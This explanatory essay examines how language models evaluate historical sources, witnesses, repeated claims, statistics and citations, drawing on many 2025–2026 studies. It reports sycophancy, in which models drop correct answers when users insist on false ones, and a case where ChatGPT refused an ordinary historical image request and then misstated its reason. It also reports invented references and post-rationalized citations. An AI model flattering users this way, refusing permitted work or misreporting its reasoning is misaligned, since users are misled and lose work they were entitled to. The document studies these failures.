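The case against Sand is strongest when the model is given the documents. In *The Machine's Silences*, Sanjurjo (2026) describes a year of reading the records of a nineteenth-century Havana prison with a model that transcribes the handwriting quickly and mostly accurately. Few people have ever read these records, so the model is making primary sources more accessible. It most often errs by leaving something out, such as a note in the margin or the line recording a prisoner's death, and a reader won't notice the omission without checking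 the page. Finn and Khosrowi see similar benefits and risks in chatbots that answer from an archive's own documents. In *The Implications of Fast History*, Humphries (2026) goes further and argues that the newest models can increasingly do a historian's research from start to finish, although some readers objected that the example behind this claim wasn't typical of historical work.

Sand is therefore largely right about chatbots that answer from training memory, especially when they are asked about people who left few records. Sand's argument is much weaker for a model that can read the diary.

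### When to defer to the user

The user from Terni knows some things that no newspaper or training text contains. Historians ask whether an author could have known what they report, and the same question is useful for judging a user's account.

| What the user says | How to treat it |
|---|---|
| "I was terrified that day." | Accept it, because nobody is better placed to know |
| "You misunderstood, I meant the other strike." | Accept it, because the user decides what the question is |
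| "The police charged first." | Treat it as one witness's recollection and compare it with other accounts |
| "Trastulli died that day, in 1953." | Keep to 1949, because documents from the time settle it |

A model should sometimes change its answer because of what a witness says. Suppose it is 95% sure of something, and a user who was there says the opposite. If the user's report has a likelihood ratio of 3.5, like the typical Titanic witness in the earlier example, the model's odds fall from 19:1 to about 5.4:1, or 84%. It should keep its answer but sound less certain. If it had been only 60% sure, the same report would lower that to 30%, and it should change its answer.

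Repeating a claim adds no evidence, so a model that changes its answer because the user keeps insisting is flattering the user, which researchers call sycophancy. *AssertBench* is designed to isolate sycophancy by giving a model the same well-supported fact twice, once with a user who calls it true and once with a user who calls it false.

Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, tested how often models give in when a user insists on a false answer. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in two different wordings, then had a user contradict it, assert a false answer, repeat it and appeal to an authority. Llama 3.2 3B gave in on 96% of the questions, and the larger Qwen 3.5 9B on 55%. A separate, stricter test showed that Llama hadn't lost the facts. The researchers took 46 cases in which it had given in and asked the question again. It gave the right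 answer 16 times with the whole conversation still in its input, and 23 times when they removed the user's pressure but kept its first, correct answer. When they left only the original question and a neutral acknowledgment, it was right 42 times. These are small models, and larger ones recovered much better. Six models accessed through online services adopted the false answer 87 times in all, and later gave the right answer in 79 of those cases with the argument still in their input.

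The repeated claims in that study came with no new evidence, but a real witness may have some. The model could tell the user from Terni that the newspaper dates Trastulli's death to March 1949, then ask what they remember about October 1953.

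## How models choose between supplied sources

A search tool may give a model two documents that disagree about something the model never learned in training. The model then has to judge each document by who wrote it and whether its contents make sense. Researchers usually test this with invented people, places and events, or with altered real articles, so that no model can already know the answer. The drawback is that these tests don't involve real disputes about the past.

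### Which kinds of source models prefer

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models, which anyone can download, pairs of tables about the same fictional person, building or event. The two tables differed in one detail, such as a woman's nationality, and the model had to choose between the two answers. The researchers made 7,440 of these pairs. They showed each pair without sources, then credited each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, social media user or named person. They measured how much the sources changed the model's answer:

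source preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

If a model gives answer A a probability of 50% without sources, and 70% when table A comes from a civil registry and table B from a social media user, its preference for the registry is 20 percentage points. Subtracting the 50% removes any leaning toward A that has nothing to do with the sources. The researchers also showed each pair in both orders, because many models favor the first or second answer regardless of its content.

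All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one without. Eleven of them ranked both kinds of institution (government and newspapers) above both kinds of individual (named people and social media users). Across all the models, government ranked first and newspapers second.

A historian might well rank these sources the same way. The people were only names, such as "Natalie Kennedy", with no hint of how they would know the answer, while a civil registry should have a record of when someone was born. The experiment doesn't show whether a model would abandon this order for an individual who was better placed to know. If it wouldn't, it is applying a fixed ranking like the ones that failed in the Titanic case. Schuster and colleagues mention an exception, a 1951 study in which Americans trusted the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer over the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* on atomic submarines.

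All the models also favored newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", eight of the models gave it an average probability below 10%, even when the tables had no sources and the models had no basis for choosing between them.

Models do much worse at telling real news sites apart. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for figures such as Angola's ratio of teachers to pupils in 1984. They then told the model that one of 132 real news sites gave a certain figure, often one they had altered, and asked again. A model with good judgment would move further toward a figure from a more reliable site, but these models were close to chance at this. A site's popularity influenced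 them about twice as much as its reliability, though neither had much effect. Newer and larger models were no better. These results fit those for invented sources if models respond to the broad difference between a registry and a username but not to finer differences between news sites.

Models can also have strong preferences among well-known names. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on pairs of articles with the same content but different publishers' names, and several models consistently favored some publishers over others. Some of these preferences sensibly depended on the subject. Models chose *The New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health, but 19% of the time for papers on computer vision. Other preferences depended on superficial features of the label. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's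 fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name and 53% of the time under its handle on X.

### Repeated reports and separate origins

Schuster and colleagues then took their strongest kind of source, government agencies, and their weakest, social media users, and gave the social media answer extra support in three ways.

| Support for the social media answer | New evidence? | Average change in preference |
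|---|---|---|
| One user's table, shown twice | No | 30.0 points |
| Identical tables from two users, shown separately | Yes, if the users are independent | 33.9 points |
| One table, credited to both users | Yes, if the users are independent | 6.2 points |

The models responded to how often the text appeared, and hardly at all to how many people it was attributed to. Adding a second user's name to a table made little difference, but printing one user's table twice made all 13 models prefer it to the government's. Giving a claim more weight because it is repeated, without new evidence, is called repetition bias.

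Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested repetition on a different set of 13 models, including some recent commercial ones. They wrote 500 fictional scenarios with conflicting reports about, for example, where an item is or who has been assigned a task. Each scenario states where every report came from. In one part of the test, they first repeated a report, then had a second messenger pass on the same original record, and finally had the second messenger pass on a separate record. Only the last change adds an independent account. The table shows how many percentage points each change shifted the models' choices, with a minus sign for a shift in the opposite direction.

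| Model | Report repeated | Second messenger, same origin | Second messenger, separate origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7.0 | 8.3 | 20.0 |

A perfect judge would have zeros in the first two columns, and GPT-5.4 comes close. Every model in the table responded most to a separate origin, but repetition and a second messenger together moved Claude Opus 4.7 by 27 points, as much as a separate origin did. GPT-6 Sol made the opposite mistake and counted repetition against a report.

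These results are much better than those for the repeated tables, for at least two possible reasons. Most of the models are newer, and the scenarios state where each report came from, whereas the tables gave only a name. The studies can't show which difference matters more. If the stated origins matter more, the good results won't carry over to ordinary search results, where someone first has to work out who copied from whom.

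Other research suggests that repetition bias is common but not universal. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, showed four small models a simulated social media feed in which one statement appeared five times, then asked them to rate statements from 1 to 7. Gemma-3-4b rated repeated statements as truer than new ones. Qwen2.5-7B did too, but it also rated them as more interesting and more important, so the effect wasn't specific to truth. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings didn't change. Even within one model, the effect depends on the question. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) reports that repeating an assertion changes some answers at once, some only after many repetitions, and some never.

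### Naming the better source without using it

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether models use source history, the record of how often a source's earlier reports proved correct. They presented two sources that contradicted each other. One had been right in seven of its eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. They asked the model which source had the better record and, in a separate request, asked it to choose between the two claims, A and B. They then swapped the records and asked again.

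history effect = P(chooses B | B's source has the better record) − P(chooses B | A's source has the better record)

A model that ignores the records scores 0, and one that always follows the better record scores 100 points.

| Model | Names the better source | History effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
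| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |

The right answer in these scenarios is unknown, so the researchers don't call any of these choices correct. But we can calculate which claim is the better bet. Eight reports are a small sample, so a cautious estimate of a source's accuracy is (correct reports + 1) ÷ (all reports + 2). This gives 80% for the better source and 50% for the other. If one of the two claims must be true, neither is more likely in advance, and the sources' errors are independent, the odds in favor of the better source are

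(0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5) = 4

GPT-6 Sol was therefore right to choose the better source every time, but it should be only about 80% confident in each choice. The study recorded the model's choices but not its confidence, so it can't show whether the model would be overconfident.

Qwen3.8-27B understood the records less well than its 99.5% suggests. It almost never recognized when both sources had the same record, and in a separate check it gave both sources' exact scores only 36% of the time. But misreading the records doesn't explain why these models ignored them. For Qwen3.5-27B, the history effect was still only 0.7 points when the researchers counted just the scenarios in which it had named the better source both times. Part of the explanation may be that the researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning for the Qwen models but ran the commercial models with their providers' own settings.

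In another part of the test, changing the order of the reports in the text shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 44 points toward whichever report came last, even though the order was irrelevant. GPT-6 Sol's choices barely depended on the order. They depended almost entirely on when the events happened, which is relevant because a later event can change an item's location.

In a different test, the same Qwen3.5-27B made more use of a track record than any other model. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, gave six models a 20-week log of river forecasts by two fictional villagers, one of whom had been right 18 times and the other 10. The models then rated how likely a new forecast was to be true, from 0 to 100. Qwen3.5-27B rated the forecast 41 points higher when it came from the better forecaster, while the other models rated it 15 to 38 points higher. Guan asked about one claim at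 a time and let the models reason briefly before answering. A model that ignores source histories in one format may therefore use them well in another.

Guan also tested how far this trust extended. Five of the six models gave extra weight to the better forecaster's natural explanations for other village events, such as that conditions in the goat pens had caused a fever. They gave almost no extra weight to explanations involving spirits, though they also thought these very unlikely to begin with.

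*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) found a similar gap between naming the better source and using it when models were given whole documents. GPT-4o wrote the documents, which described fictional government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and *The New York Times* to Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan and a fan fiction site. Each document carried a web address, and the models were told to ignore untrustworthy sources. The error rates below are for fan fiction, alone or paired with *Britannica*. They describe mid-2025, and newer models have since replaced all the ones tested.

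| Model | Fan fiction alone: answered instead of abstaining | The two contradict each other: failed to give *Britannica*'s answer | Summary of the two: used the fan fiction's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% | 7% | 7% |
| o4-mini | 97% | 2% | 34% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 3% | 49% |

When asked directly, all the models could identify the better sources. The reasoning models (all but GPT-4o in the table) usually favored *Britannica* when it contradicted the fan fiction. Without a contradiction, they often repeated the invented claim. In one case, Gemini's reasoning described fan fiction as creative writing, not a factual source, but its summary still included the story's grant program.

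For part of this test, Ahdritz and Kleiman took 413 pairs of real news articles on the same subject, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, and inserted a trivial invented detail that differed between the two. Gemini's error rate was 24%, compared with 9% on the invented documents, perhaps because two news articles look more alike than an encyclopedia and a story do. Some of its errors were refusals to answer. In one case, it replied that it didn't know the color of Colin Powell's shirt, although it also identified the Reuters article as more trustworthy.

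Abstaining is the right response to fan fiction, but it would often be wrong in history, where the only source may be a poor one. In that case, a model could report the claim, name the source and explain why the evidence is weak. A test that accepts only "I don't know" would mark that answer as an error.

A model's stated opinion of a source is an unreliable guide to how it will use that source. Schuster and colleagues asked their models which of two sources was more credible and compared the answers with the models' earlier choices. The answers usually matched the choices, but clearly contradicted them in 38 of 195 comparisons.

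### Impossible statistics

Some claims are suspect regardless of who makes them because their numbers can't be right. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested whether six models notice such claims. They wrote workplace chats about venture capital, marketing and public health. In each chat, a senior colleague, an outside institution, an analyst and a third party gave conflicting estimates, and the model had to give its own. The analyst gave either a number alone or a number and a sensible method, with valid statistics, impossible statistics or none.

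In one chat, the analyst has studied 2,400 accounts and estimates that a company keeps 75% of its customers, with a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%. For a simple random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 2,400) = 1.7 percentage points

The analyst's margin is 0.03 points, which would take a sample of about eight million.

Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence with a Source Preference Index:

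index = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) ÷ (analyst's estimate − average of the other sources)

On this index, a model scores 0 if it ignores the analyst and 1 if it adopts the analyst's figure. In another version of the chat, the other sources averaged about 82%, while the analyst gave 49%, with an equally impossible interval. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that "something seems off" about the interval, then estimated 52% to 55%, an index of 0.8 to 0.9.

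When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, adding valid statistics to a sensible method increased the analyst's influence, and adding impossible statistics increased it about 74% as much. The analyst's total influence differed even less between the two cases, because most of it came from the description of the method. The table shows how well the models spotted each flaw when they saw the claim alone, alongside the analyst's influence in the group chat.

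| Model | Spotted the impossible interval | Spotted the marketing flaw | Spotted the public health flaw | Index, impossible statistics | Index, valid statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 15% | 96% | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 7% | 97% | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 84% | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 23% | 20% | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Qwen 32B | 95% | 1% | 93% | 0.24 | 0.24 |
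| OLMo 3.1 Think | 97% | 0% | 75% | 0.65 | 0.71 |

The paper's summary, that models can detect the false statistics on their own, is true of the interval and mostly true of the public health figure. It isn't true of the marketing flaw, a *p*-value smaller than an experiment in 14 regions could produce. Models rarely spotted this flaw even when they saw nothing else, so they couldn't have been expected to catch it in a chat. The test of single claims also included an instruction to look for statistical problems, which the chat lacked.

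When models were asked which source they would rely on most, but not for an estimate, they chose the analyst with impossible statistics 76% to 100% of the time and an analyst who gave only a number 7% to 36% of the time. This suggests that they weren't just drawn toward a precise number. Technical language alone didn't have this effect, since a method that was wrong for the question added little influence. The models could tell a suitable method from an unsuitable one, but they didn't check whether the numbers were possible.

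Pradhan and Goley looked for the cause inside two of the models, Qwen and OLMo, using probes. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts one fact from the numbers a model computes as it processes a text. Pradhan and Goley trained probes to separate valid statistics from impossible ones in one subject, then tested them on another subject. A score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

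| What the probe had to separate | Text the model was reading | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and impossible statistics | The claim alone | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Valid and impossible statistics | The group chat | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Suitable and unsuitable methods | The group chat | 0.83 | 0.92 |

In the group chat, the probes still detected whether the method was suitable but could hardly detect whether the statistics were possible. The second kind of information seems to be missing, or at least hard to find, by the time the model has processed the whole chat. By contrast, the models that did not use source histories had the relevant information, because they could name the better source when asked.

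The scores of 0.87 and 0.88 are less impressive than they look, because they count a consistently wrong probe as a success. Probes trained on public health labeled every case in the other two subjects backwards and still scored 1. So the models represent something about the bad numbers in a single claim, but not a signal for "impossible" that works across subjects. The researchers also acknowledge that the chat may contain a signal too complex for their probes to find.

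If models treat numbers in historical accounts as they treated the analyst's numbers, they will trust a chronicler who gives an exact count of battle dead more than one who honestly writes "several thousand".

### A lone witness against an official record

None of these experiments gave a model conflicting eyewitness and official accounts of the same event, so any conclusion about that case is an inference from their results.

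Suppose one of these models had existed in August 1912 and been given the British inquiry's finding that the Titanic sank in one piece, along with Emily Ryerson's statement that it seemed to break in half. Regardless of whether Ryerson could see the ship, a preference for institutions would push the model toward the inquiry's finding, and repetition bias would push it further if a search tool also returned five newspaper articles repeating that finding.

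Preferring the official record is a reasonable default when an institution routinely records a fact and has nothing to gain by changing it, as with the date of Luigi Trastulli's death in Terni. It is a bad default when the institution's own conduct is in dispute. If a steelworker said that the police had charged first and a police report denied it, the report would be one side's account. In an earlier example, a typical witness's report had a likelihood ratio of 3.5, and a denial by an officer with something to lose had a ratio of 0.63. Their product is 2.2, so if the odds were even to begin with, the steelworker would probably be right (69%). A different motive or a worse view of the street could change the answer, but the report's official status shouldn't decide it. Schuster and colleagues similarly note in their ethics statement that individuals from marginalized groups can be more credible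 than the institutional view.

A model may also disregard a witness completely because of how someone describes them. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) had models from OpenAI and Anthropic guess which of two urns a colored chip came from. Another participant drew a chip from the same urn and reported its color, and the model had to judge how reliable that report was. The models weren't told that the reports were true 80% of the time, which meant a report could have a likelihood ratio of up to 4. Models often rated the participant's reliability at exactly 50%, which gives the report a ratio of 1, meaning it provides no evidence about the urn.

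How often models dismissed a participant's report depended on how the participant was described. In the most extreme case, one model dismissed the report 46% of the time when the participant was Black and 9% of the time when the participant was white. Models often wrote that they were not using the person's race, but in trying to ignore race they also discarded the report. When they did assess a Black participant, they trusted that person slightly more than a white one, so an audit of only those cases would have missed the gap in dismissals. The gap mostly closed when models received feedback over several rounds on whether the reports had been true, but a witness to a single historical event seldom has such a record.

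A report about a colored chip is much simpler than testimony, so the same thing may not happen with a witness to a riot or a shipwreck. If it does, it will be hard to avoid, because historians have good reasons to include a witness's age, race and position. These details can help show where the witness was standing, what they would have understood, and what they risked by speaking.

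## Whether a model can say where a claim came from

Every method for weighing accounts depends on knowing where each one came from, and models are often wrong about that. For example, the ChatGPT test mentioned earlier, which Waddington described in November 2026, concerned *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic children's book published in Nazi Germany in 1938. Waddington wanted the exact date because the persecution of Jews grew much worse over that year, so the date affects how historians read the book. ChatGPT answered that Julius Streicher had written it, but Streicher was the publisher and Ernst Hiemer the author. ChatGPT also found a real entry in Joseph Goebbels's diary, then denied it in a later session. In a third session, it linked to what it described as a scholarly resource, but the file was a neo-Nazi edition with a preface honoring the publisher as a martyr.

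Waddington caught these errors because she already knew the subject. A program that looks only for broken links would have accepted the neo-Nazi edition, because that edition exists. One historian's experience can't show how often such errors happen, and the larger studies each measure only part of the problem. A cited source may not exist, may exist but not support the claim, or may support the claim but have played no part in the answer, which the model took from its training.

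### Does the source exist?

A program can check a web link by requesting the page and, if that fails, looking for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) counted a dead link as stale if the archive had a copy and as invented if it did not. Across ten models, all since replaced by newer ones, 3% to 13% of links were invented and 5% to 18% were dead, whether stale or invented. A real page that nobody archived would count as invented, so the rates of invented links could be somewhat too high, although the researchers consider them conservative.

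Rao and colleagues also report that "deep research" agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models that ran a simpler search. But they tested only two agents, and Google's supplied nearly three-quarters of the links, so the average mostly reflects its rate of 13.3%. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5% of its links, a lower share than any of OpenAI's simpler search models.

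Broken links are fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a tool for checking and correcting their links, the share of dead links fell to under 1%. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20%, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors. A smaller model used the tool but kept proposing links that had already been flagged.

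Academic references need a different check, because many have no link. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 111 million references from 2.5 million papers and searched for their titles in two large databases, then in Google Scholar. A few titles always fail to match because of typing errors or obscure journals, so the researchers used the failure rate from before chatbots were common as a baseline and attributed the later excess to language models.

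| Collection | Invented references, August 2025 |
|---|---|
| SSRN (preprints in social science, law and the humanities) | 1.91% |
| arXiv (preprints in physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% |
| PubMed Central (published biomedical papers) | 0.27% |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 0.21% |

For the whole of 2025, they estimated 146,932 invented references in these four collections. They did not identify each one individually but subtracted the baseline and assumed that the trend up to August continued until December, so only the rough size of the number is meaningful. It is probably too low, since the method detects only titles that don't exist, not real papers cited for things they don't contain.

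Most of the affected papers had only a few invented references among many real ones, so the invented ones are hard to spot. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of invented references got past arXiv's moderators, and that 85% of those in a set of biology preprints survived into the published versions. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three language research conferences in 2024 and 2025. Some invented papers now have entries in Google Scholar because other papers cite them, which is a new form of circular sourcing.

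Invented sources are harder for archives to rule out, because a letter in a box may be the only copy and no database lists every such letter. *Important notice*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), warns that chatbots invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and platforms. Vergano's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* gives the example of an "International Humanitarian Digital Repository" that doesn't exist. The Library of Virginia told Vergano that ChatGPT now generates an estimated 15% of the reference questions it receives by email. Some of these are about invented records, and staff find it "much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist" than to check a published work.

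An invented record can also make an archive look as if it is hiding something. The Red Cross therefore added to its notice that a missing reference does not mean it is withholding information. It also claimed that chatbots can't indicate when no information exists, which is too strong. DeepSeek indicated that none existed when Sand asked about a Japanese schoolgirl's wartime diary.

Some journals now forbid authors to invent sources with AI. The Chinese history journal *Shilin* announced such a ban in October 2026, according to 澎湃新闻's *人工智能虚构史料、伪造文献频现* (2026), and also forbade AI-generated references that authors haven't checked. Authors who enlarge or crop a historical photograph or an image of a document must supply the original scan if the editors ask for it.

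### Does the source support the claim?

Google shows an AI Overview, a short generated answer with links, above many of its search results. The feature has 2.5 billion users a month, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026). *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) split 7,491 of these answers into 98,020 claims and used a language model to compare each claim with the pages the answer cited.

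| Label | What the cited pages do |
|---|---|
| Clear | State the claim |
| Vague | Imply the claim without stating it |
| Ambiguous | Conflict with one another |
| Incorrect | Contradict the claim |
| Omitted | Don't address the claim |

*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field, summarizes the finding that about 11% of the claims lacked enough support. Human reviewers agreed with the automatic checker on 98 of 100 sample verdicts, and the checker had been too lenient in the other two.

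Another test, by the AI startup Oumi, produced a much worse figure. Oumi ran 4,326 factual questions through Google in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the underlying model. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprinted *New York Times* article, reports that accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but that the share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them also rose, from 37% to 56%. Answers that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from 54% of the total to 40%.

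The 11% and 56% figures can both be right, because the first counts claims and the second counts whole answers. If each claim had an 11% chance of lacking support, independently of the rest, an answer with seven claims would have a 1 − 0.89⁷ = 56% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim. Real errors probably cluster in some answers, and the two studies used different questions, so the exact match is a coincidence. Google objects that Oumi's questions contain mistakes and don't resemble real searches. Oumi also used its own AI product to judge support, which is a reason to have someone else check the result.

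In one wrong answer, the overview said that Bob Marley's home in Jamaica became a museum in 1987. It linked to a Facebook page that gave no date, a travel blog that was inexact, and a Wikipedia article that gave both 1986 and 1987. The museum opened on May 11, 1986, as the *Daily Gleaner* reported the next day. All three links worked, but none led the reader to the newspaper, an archival record that settles the question.

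A page can also support a claim without being good evidence for it. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines and ran the pages the engines cited through an AI-text detector. Of the pages it could read, the detector labeled about 16% as AI-generated. Such detectors make mistakes, and an AI-written page isn't necessarily wrong. But if a model wrote the page from the same web articles that the search engine's model learned from, the page's agreement with the search engine adds little evidence for the claim.

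### Did the source cause the answer?

Suppose a model says Luigi Trastulli died in March 1949 and cites a newspaper from that month. The newspaper exists and contains the date, but the model may have taken the date from what it learned in training and then looked for a document that matched. Researchers call this post-rationalization. It misleads readers, who will assume the model relied on the newspaper, when it might have given the same date even if the newspaper had printed a different one.

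The most direct test is to take the document away. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) scores a document's effect on a claim as

effect = P(claim | document present) − P(claim | document removed)

If the model answers "1949" 95% of the time with the newspaper in its input and 93% of the time without it, the newspaper's effect is only 2 percentage points. But a small effect is hard to interpret when several documents agree. If the input contains two newspapers with the same date, removing either one may change nothing, even though the model relied on both.

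Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, used a different test to see whether copied words could shift a citation to another passage. They gave a small Qwen model five passages and a question, and required a citation after every sentence. They then copied four words from the model's answer into a passage it hadn't cited and asked again. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead.

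The citation moved in this way for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions about Wikipedia passages. Khan and Bhuyan summarize this as "roughly one citation in seven," but the combined rate for the three sets is 13%, or about one in eight. On web pages the rate was only 2.9%. The test has other limits. A model that cited the plot summary was arguably following instructions, because the summary did contain part of the answer once the researchers had added the words. A model that answered from memory would pass the test if it kept its citation in place.

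*The Deterministic Horizon* repeats an earlier and much higher figure, that up to 57% of citations are post-rationalized. Such figures depend heavily on the comparison. In one version of their test, Khan and Bhuyan added the words to a passage that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited that passage somewhere in its new answer 79% to 90% of the time, but it did so 100% of the time without the added words, so the high rate doesn't show that the words caused the citation.

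They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse. This is unsurprising, because a right answer earned the full reward even with the wrong citation. The agents had to work from fixed passages instead of searching, so the result may not hold for their normal use.

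Users can't tell where a claim came from by looking at the list of links. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) notes that the pages an AI search engine visits differ from those it cites. Asking the model isn't reliable either. ChatGPT refused Waddington's request for a picture of a German soldier in 1940 but drew one for 1941. It explained that 1940 was more closely associated with Nazi ideology, even though Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941.

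### Why training memory loses its sources

Naming sources is even harder for a model that has been given no documents, because training doesn't require it to record where it learned something. It may learn a fact, or even a whole passage, without retaining who wrote it. When Waddington gave Gemini a passage from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*, Gemini attributed it to a book by the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart and wrote a plausible analysis based on that mistake.

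Source-aware training adds a label to each document before the model learns from it, to help the model say where a claim came from. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues tested the idea on 100,000 short documents about invented people. They gave each document a code, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh", and trained a small model on the text and codes. They then used questions about half of the documents to teach the model to cite the codes.

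A code placed once at the end of a document worked badly on the other half, apparently because the model linked it to the document as a whole instead of to each fact. When the code came after every sentence, the model's first choice of source was right for 47% of the questions it answered correctly. But repeating the code made the training text about 80% longer and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose.

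Tracing claims to their sources is harder with real documents. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used document titles as labels. Adding the title to the end of each chunk of text achieved little. They got better results by also training on generated practice questions, some about the contents of a named document and others requiring an answer that cited the right titles. The table shows citation precision, the share of a model's citations that were correct, for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and for GPT-4.1, which had neither kind of extra training.

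| Documents | Qwen, titles only | Qwen, titles and practice questions | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24% | 31% | 23% |
| General web pages | 9% | 29% | 0% |
| Scientific papers | 2% | 33% | 0% |
| Invented documents | 2% | 24% | Not tested |

GPT-4.1 probably did better on Wikipedia because an article's title is usually the name of its subject, which a model can guess. The comparison is a little unfair, since the researchers made the Qwen models choose from a list of real titles but couldn't do the same with GPT-4.1. Even so, two in three citations were wrong in the best Qwen result.

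Training for longer on the same pages doesn't solve the problem. In a separate test on the invented documents, longer training raised the share of documents the model could name when shown their full text, from 27% to 75%. But the share of its own answers that it could trace to a source fell from 8% to 6%. With practice questions, the two figures were 95% and 54%. Huang and colleagues also found that citing from memory worked better than citing search results when the search was poor, and worse when it was good, so a model could use both.

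The larger problem for history is that these methods find a document containing a fact, which may not be where the fact originated. Khalifa and colleagues made sure that each fact appeared in only one document, but a claim about the Titanic may appear in thousands, many of them copies of copies. A model that learned to cite any of them would pass a test of whether the cited document supports the claim, but wouldn't help a reader find the original witness. Developers could label documents with the author, date and sources instead of a title alone, but someone would have to identify those first.

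### Tracing an answer to the training text

Software can also search the training text after a model has answered. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that does this for OLMo, a family of models whose public training text contains 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. The tool uses an index of every position in the text, sorted by the words that follow, so it can look up a phrase the way a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. In about four and a half seconds, it finds the longest phrases in the answer that appear word for word in the training text, keeps the rarest, and displays up to ten documents containing each one.

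When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair," the tool found documents containing those exact words, often with the address of the original page. A reader could then judge whether the page was reliable, which isn't possible using only what the model remembers from training.

Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that a document caused the answer or supports it. The phrase "the ship broke in two" would also match a 1912 article that denied the ship had broken. The tool samples at random when more than ten passages match, so the earliest passage could easily be missing from the results.

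It also misses paraphrases. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on computer code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method at ranking the true source near the top, because each new name interrupted the match. A historian who retells a survivor's story in new words would presumably interrupt the match in the same way. Most companies also keep their training text private, so outsiders cannot run such a search on their models.

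### What archive assistants hide and what they offer

Several archives now have chatbots that search their digitized documents and answer from what they find. Because these chatbots can point to particular files, they avoid some of the problems of answering from memory of training data. Finn and Khosrowi (2025), in *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of ‘instant history’*, argue that the chatbots create a different problem by making an archive look complete, orderly and easy to read.

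People decided which papers to keep, and others decided which to digitize. Scanning can lose a change of ink or handwriting, and software can misread the words. A chatbot then picks a few documents and gives the user a tidy summary. Archibot, the assistant at the European Parliament's archives, bases each answer on at most 10 documents, which it selects from 75,000 quality-checked files out of 1.5 million. The Parliament's website nevertheless announced that its archives "now speak directly to citizens." One person on LinkedIn welcomed Archibot as a source of history that is "not intermediated, is not filtered, not opinionated."

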